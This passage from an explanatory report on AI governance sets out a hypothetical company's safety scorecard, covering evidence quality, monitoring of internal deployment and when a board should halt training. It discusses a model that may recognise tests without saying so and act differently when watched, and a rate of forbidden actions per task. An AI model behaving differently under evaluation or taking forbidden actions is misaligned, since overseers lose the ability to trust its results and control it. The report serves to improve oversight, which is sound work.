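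Even this corrected rate may be too low, since a model can suspect that it is being tested without writing that down. Fernhill could also replay real tasks from its own staff and compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in artificial tests. A large difference would be a warning, but if there were no difference, the model might have recognised both as tests. This uncertainty is a reason to give more weight to safeguards that would work even if the model were trying to cause harm, such as cutting off its internet access.

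### Putting the quality of the evidence beside the score

Directors can't take any of these problems into account if they see only a result. Four lines of Fernhill's June scorecard might look like this with the evidence added.

| Indicator | Result | Plausible range | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to capability threshold | 48 hours | 21 to 110 hours | Weak, because the test has few tasks that are hard enough |
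| Security | Attackers failed | Unknown for the current model | Weak, because the attempt predates the current model |
| Monitoring of internal deployment | 99.8% | 99.7% to 99.8% | Strong, because auditors compared complete lists of runs |
| Evidence of alignment | 0.3 forbidden actions per 1,000 tasks | Up to 3, perhaps more | Weak, because the model often suspected a test |

Fernhill passed all four of its gates in June, but only one of those results has strong evidence behind it. The range for hacking ability, which uses the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, extends above the 100-hour threshold, so the model may already have reached the level of danger the company was preparing for.

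The board therefore has to decide which part of the range to use. If it uses the central estimate, Fernhill can continue training in June. If it uses the upper end, training should have stopped in March, when the central estimate was 27 hours and the upper end was 62. OpenAI took an approach similar to the second in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability.

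Using the upper end will sometimes stop a safe model, and a company could lose its place in the market during a halt of several months. Fernhill could reduce this risk by using the upper end only for gates where a mistake would be irreversible. But the strict rule also gives the head of testing a reason to improve vague tests, because a better test may be the quickest way to restart training. The head of testing doesn't have that incentive when decisions are based on the central estimate.
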